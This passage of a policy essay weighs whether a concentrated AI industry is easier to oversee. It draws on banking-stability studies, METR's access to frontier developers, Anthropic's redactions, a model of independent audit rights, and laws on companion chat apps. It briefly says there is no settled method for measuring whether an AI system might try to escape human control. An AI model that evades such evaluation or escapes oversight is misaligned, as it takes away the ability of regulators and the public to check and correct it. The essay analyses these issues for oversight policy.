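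The same study found that banking systems were more fragile in countries whose policies and institutions restricted competition, the opposite of its result for concentration. A few banks can dominate because they outperformed the others or because the law keeps newcomers out, and the study does not support the idea that the second kind of concentration makes banking more stable. The chat laws would raise the cost of entering and staying in the market, so any concentration they caused would be of the second kind.

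Beck and colleagues also examined why concentrated banking systems tended to be more stable. If the reason were that officials could watch a few banks more closely, one might expect official rules and supervision to reduce crises. But they found no sign that capital rules, reserve requirements or prudential rules lowered the chance of a crisis. They suggest instead that concentrated systems tend to have larger, better-diversified banks, which can cover losses in one region with profits from another. Harm from a flawed AI model isn't offset in this way, since the people it harms gain nothing from the people it serves well.

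Other studies link competition to stability. *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck, 2006) assessed competition directly in 38 countries from 1980 to 2003, using the H-statistic, which measures how much banks' revenue rises when their costs rise. It equals 1 under perfect competition, where banks pass on cost increases in full, and is zero or negative for a monopoly. More competitive systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one. This held after controlling for concentration and regulation, so it does not contradict the finding of Beck and colleagues. Both findings fit a market in which a few large banks compete hard.

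In a 2006 working paper, John Boyd, Gianni De Nicoló and Abu Al Jalal examined about 2,500 individual American banks in 2003 and a larger international sample of banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004. They measured risk by how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital. Banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure.

NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* summarises the argument that large banks expecting a government rescue take greater risks, and that their size and complexity make them harder to oversee. Beck and colleagues' *Bank Concentration and Fragility* reports a related concern that merged banks become too big to discipline and use their influence to shape the rules. A regulator with three very complex firms may have as much to inspect as one with thirty simple ones. The number of companies doesn't measure this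 complexity, and frontier developers are becoming more complex as AI agents take over more of their work.

Experience after 1997 is just as mixed. Iceland's three largest banks, with assets of roughly ten times the country's annual output, failed within a week in October 2008. Canada's banking system was also concentrated, but none of its banks failed. None of these studies tests whether supervisors do better work when there are fewer banks, so banking lends little support to the claim that a few AI developers would be easier to control.

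### How much outsiders can examine

The leading developers are few enough for one small organisation to examine most of them. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a month-long pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

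The autumn assessment of Anthropic went deeper, but more of it was kept secret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

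Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, rivalry among the leading companies causes much of the secrecy, and reducing the number of small chat operators would not change it. Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate here, because a method for speeding up AI research is a trade secret, and publishing it could also speed up the race among developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for showing evaluators material that the company withholds from the public.

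The arrangement still produced open disagreement. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and evaluators read a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers learned of the dispute but could not examine all the evidence behind it.

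Shortly before the new access arrangements, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too close to Anthropic, too small and present only with Anthropic's permission. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. METR has also received access and free model use from five large developers, though it took no payment for the Anthropic work.

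The public disagreement in November counts against the charge that METR could not be independent, at least on that question. The redactions support the charge about permission. METR's staffing compares poorly with that of bank regulators. About 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the *New York Times* reported, and they did not prevent a trading loss of about $6 billion. METR had two and a half people at Anthropic, working on a narrower question.

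More inspectors would not solve the problem if they had no agreed test to apply. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore wants the evidence published so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. On that view, a few trusted inspectors with private access are a poor substitute for many outside readers, even if there are only a few companies to oversee.

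The law could give inspectors rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Burnat and Davidson model a developer that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm, while its customers decide how closely to monitor it. The developer does the minimum that customers can see. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing, 37% if customers find it hard to switch and nobody has an independent right to audit, and 27% if switching is easier but there is still no such right. Adding a strong independent audit right then reduces it to zero. The model's equations imply that in this example the right would be enough even if switching stayed hard.

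The result of zero depends on the numbers chosen for the model. The model also has only one developer, so it does not compare a concentrated market with a competitive one. But concentration can make switching harder, and the model suggests that a regulator should then worry more about who controls the evidence. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include audits and evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz went further and backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that METR had to leave out. Either step is practical partly because so few companies are involved.

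### Chat laws must reach every operator

All of this concerns large-scale safety. A regulator that knew everything about the three leading developers would still know little about how a companion app with 5,000 users responds to a suicidal teenager. The chat laws apply to operators, including those that run a hundred or more companion apps between them. Examining each app as closely as METR examined Anthropic would take one person more than fifty years.

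Outsiders can check compliance with many of these duties. Anyone can see whether an app discloses that it is a machine. Researchers tested 25 chatbots on adolescent health emergencies by holding three conversations with each, and they needed no company's permission. Reuters reviewed 50 products before Australia's rules took effect. Risk assessments and what an operator knew about a user's age are harder to check because that requires documents. For the other duties, the difficulty is making operators comply. Each operator needs its own letter and possibly its own lawsuit, and some are in countries where a state prosecutor has little power.

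Fewer operators would be easier to oversee only if the users of those that closed stayed within the law's reach. Officials would know even less about users who moved to foreign apps or to models on their own computers. The Senate draft raises a related risk. It would cover the most advanced models and, according to Stan, override state AI laws. If the final text also overrode the chat laws without replacing them, the federal government would oversee a few developers, while most of the American rules written for small companion apps would no longer apply.

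Oversight of developers can also protect some users of small apps. An app that runs on a model rented from OpenAI or Google inherits much of the model's behaviour, so a federal test of how that model handles self-harm would affect hundreds of products. The test would not apply to operators that retrain an open-weight model on their own servers, an option that best suits the most permissive companion apps.
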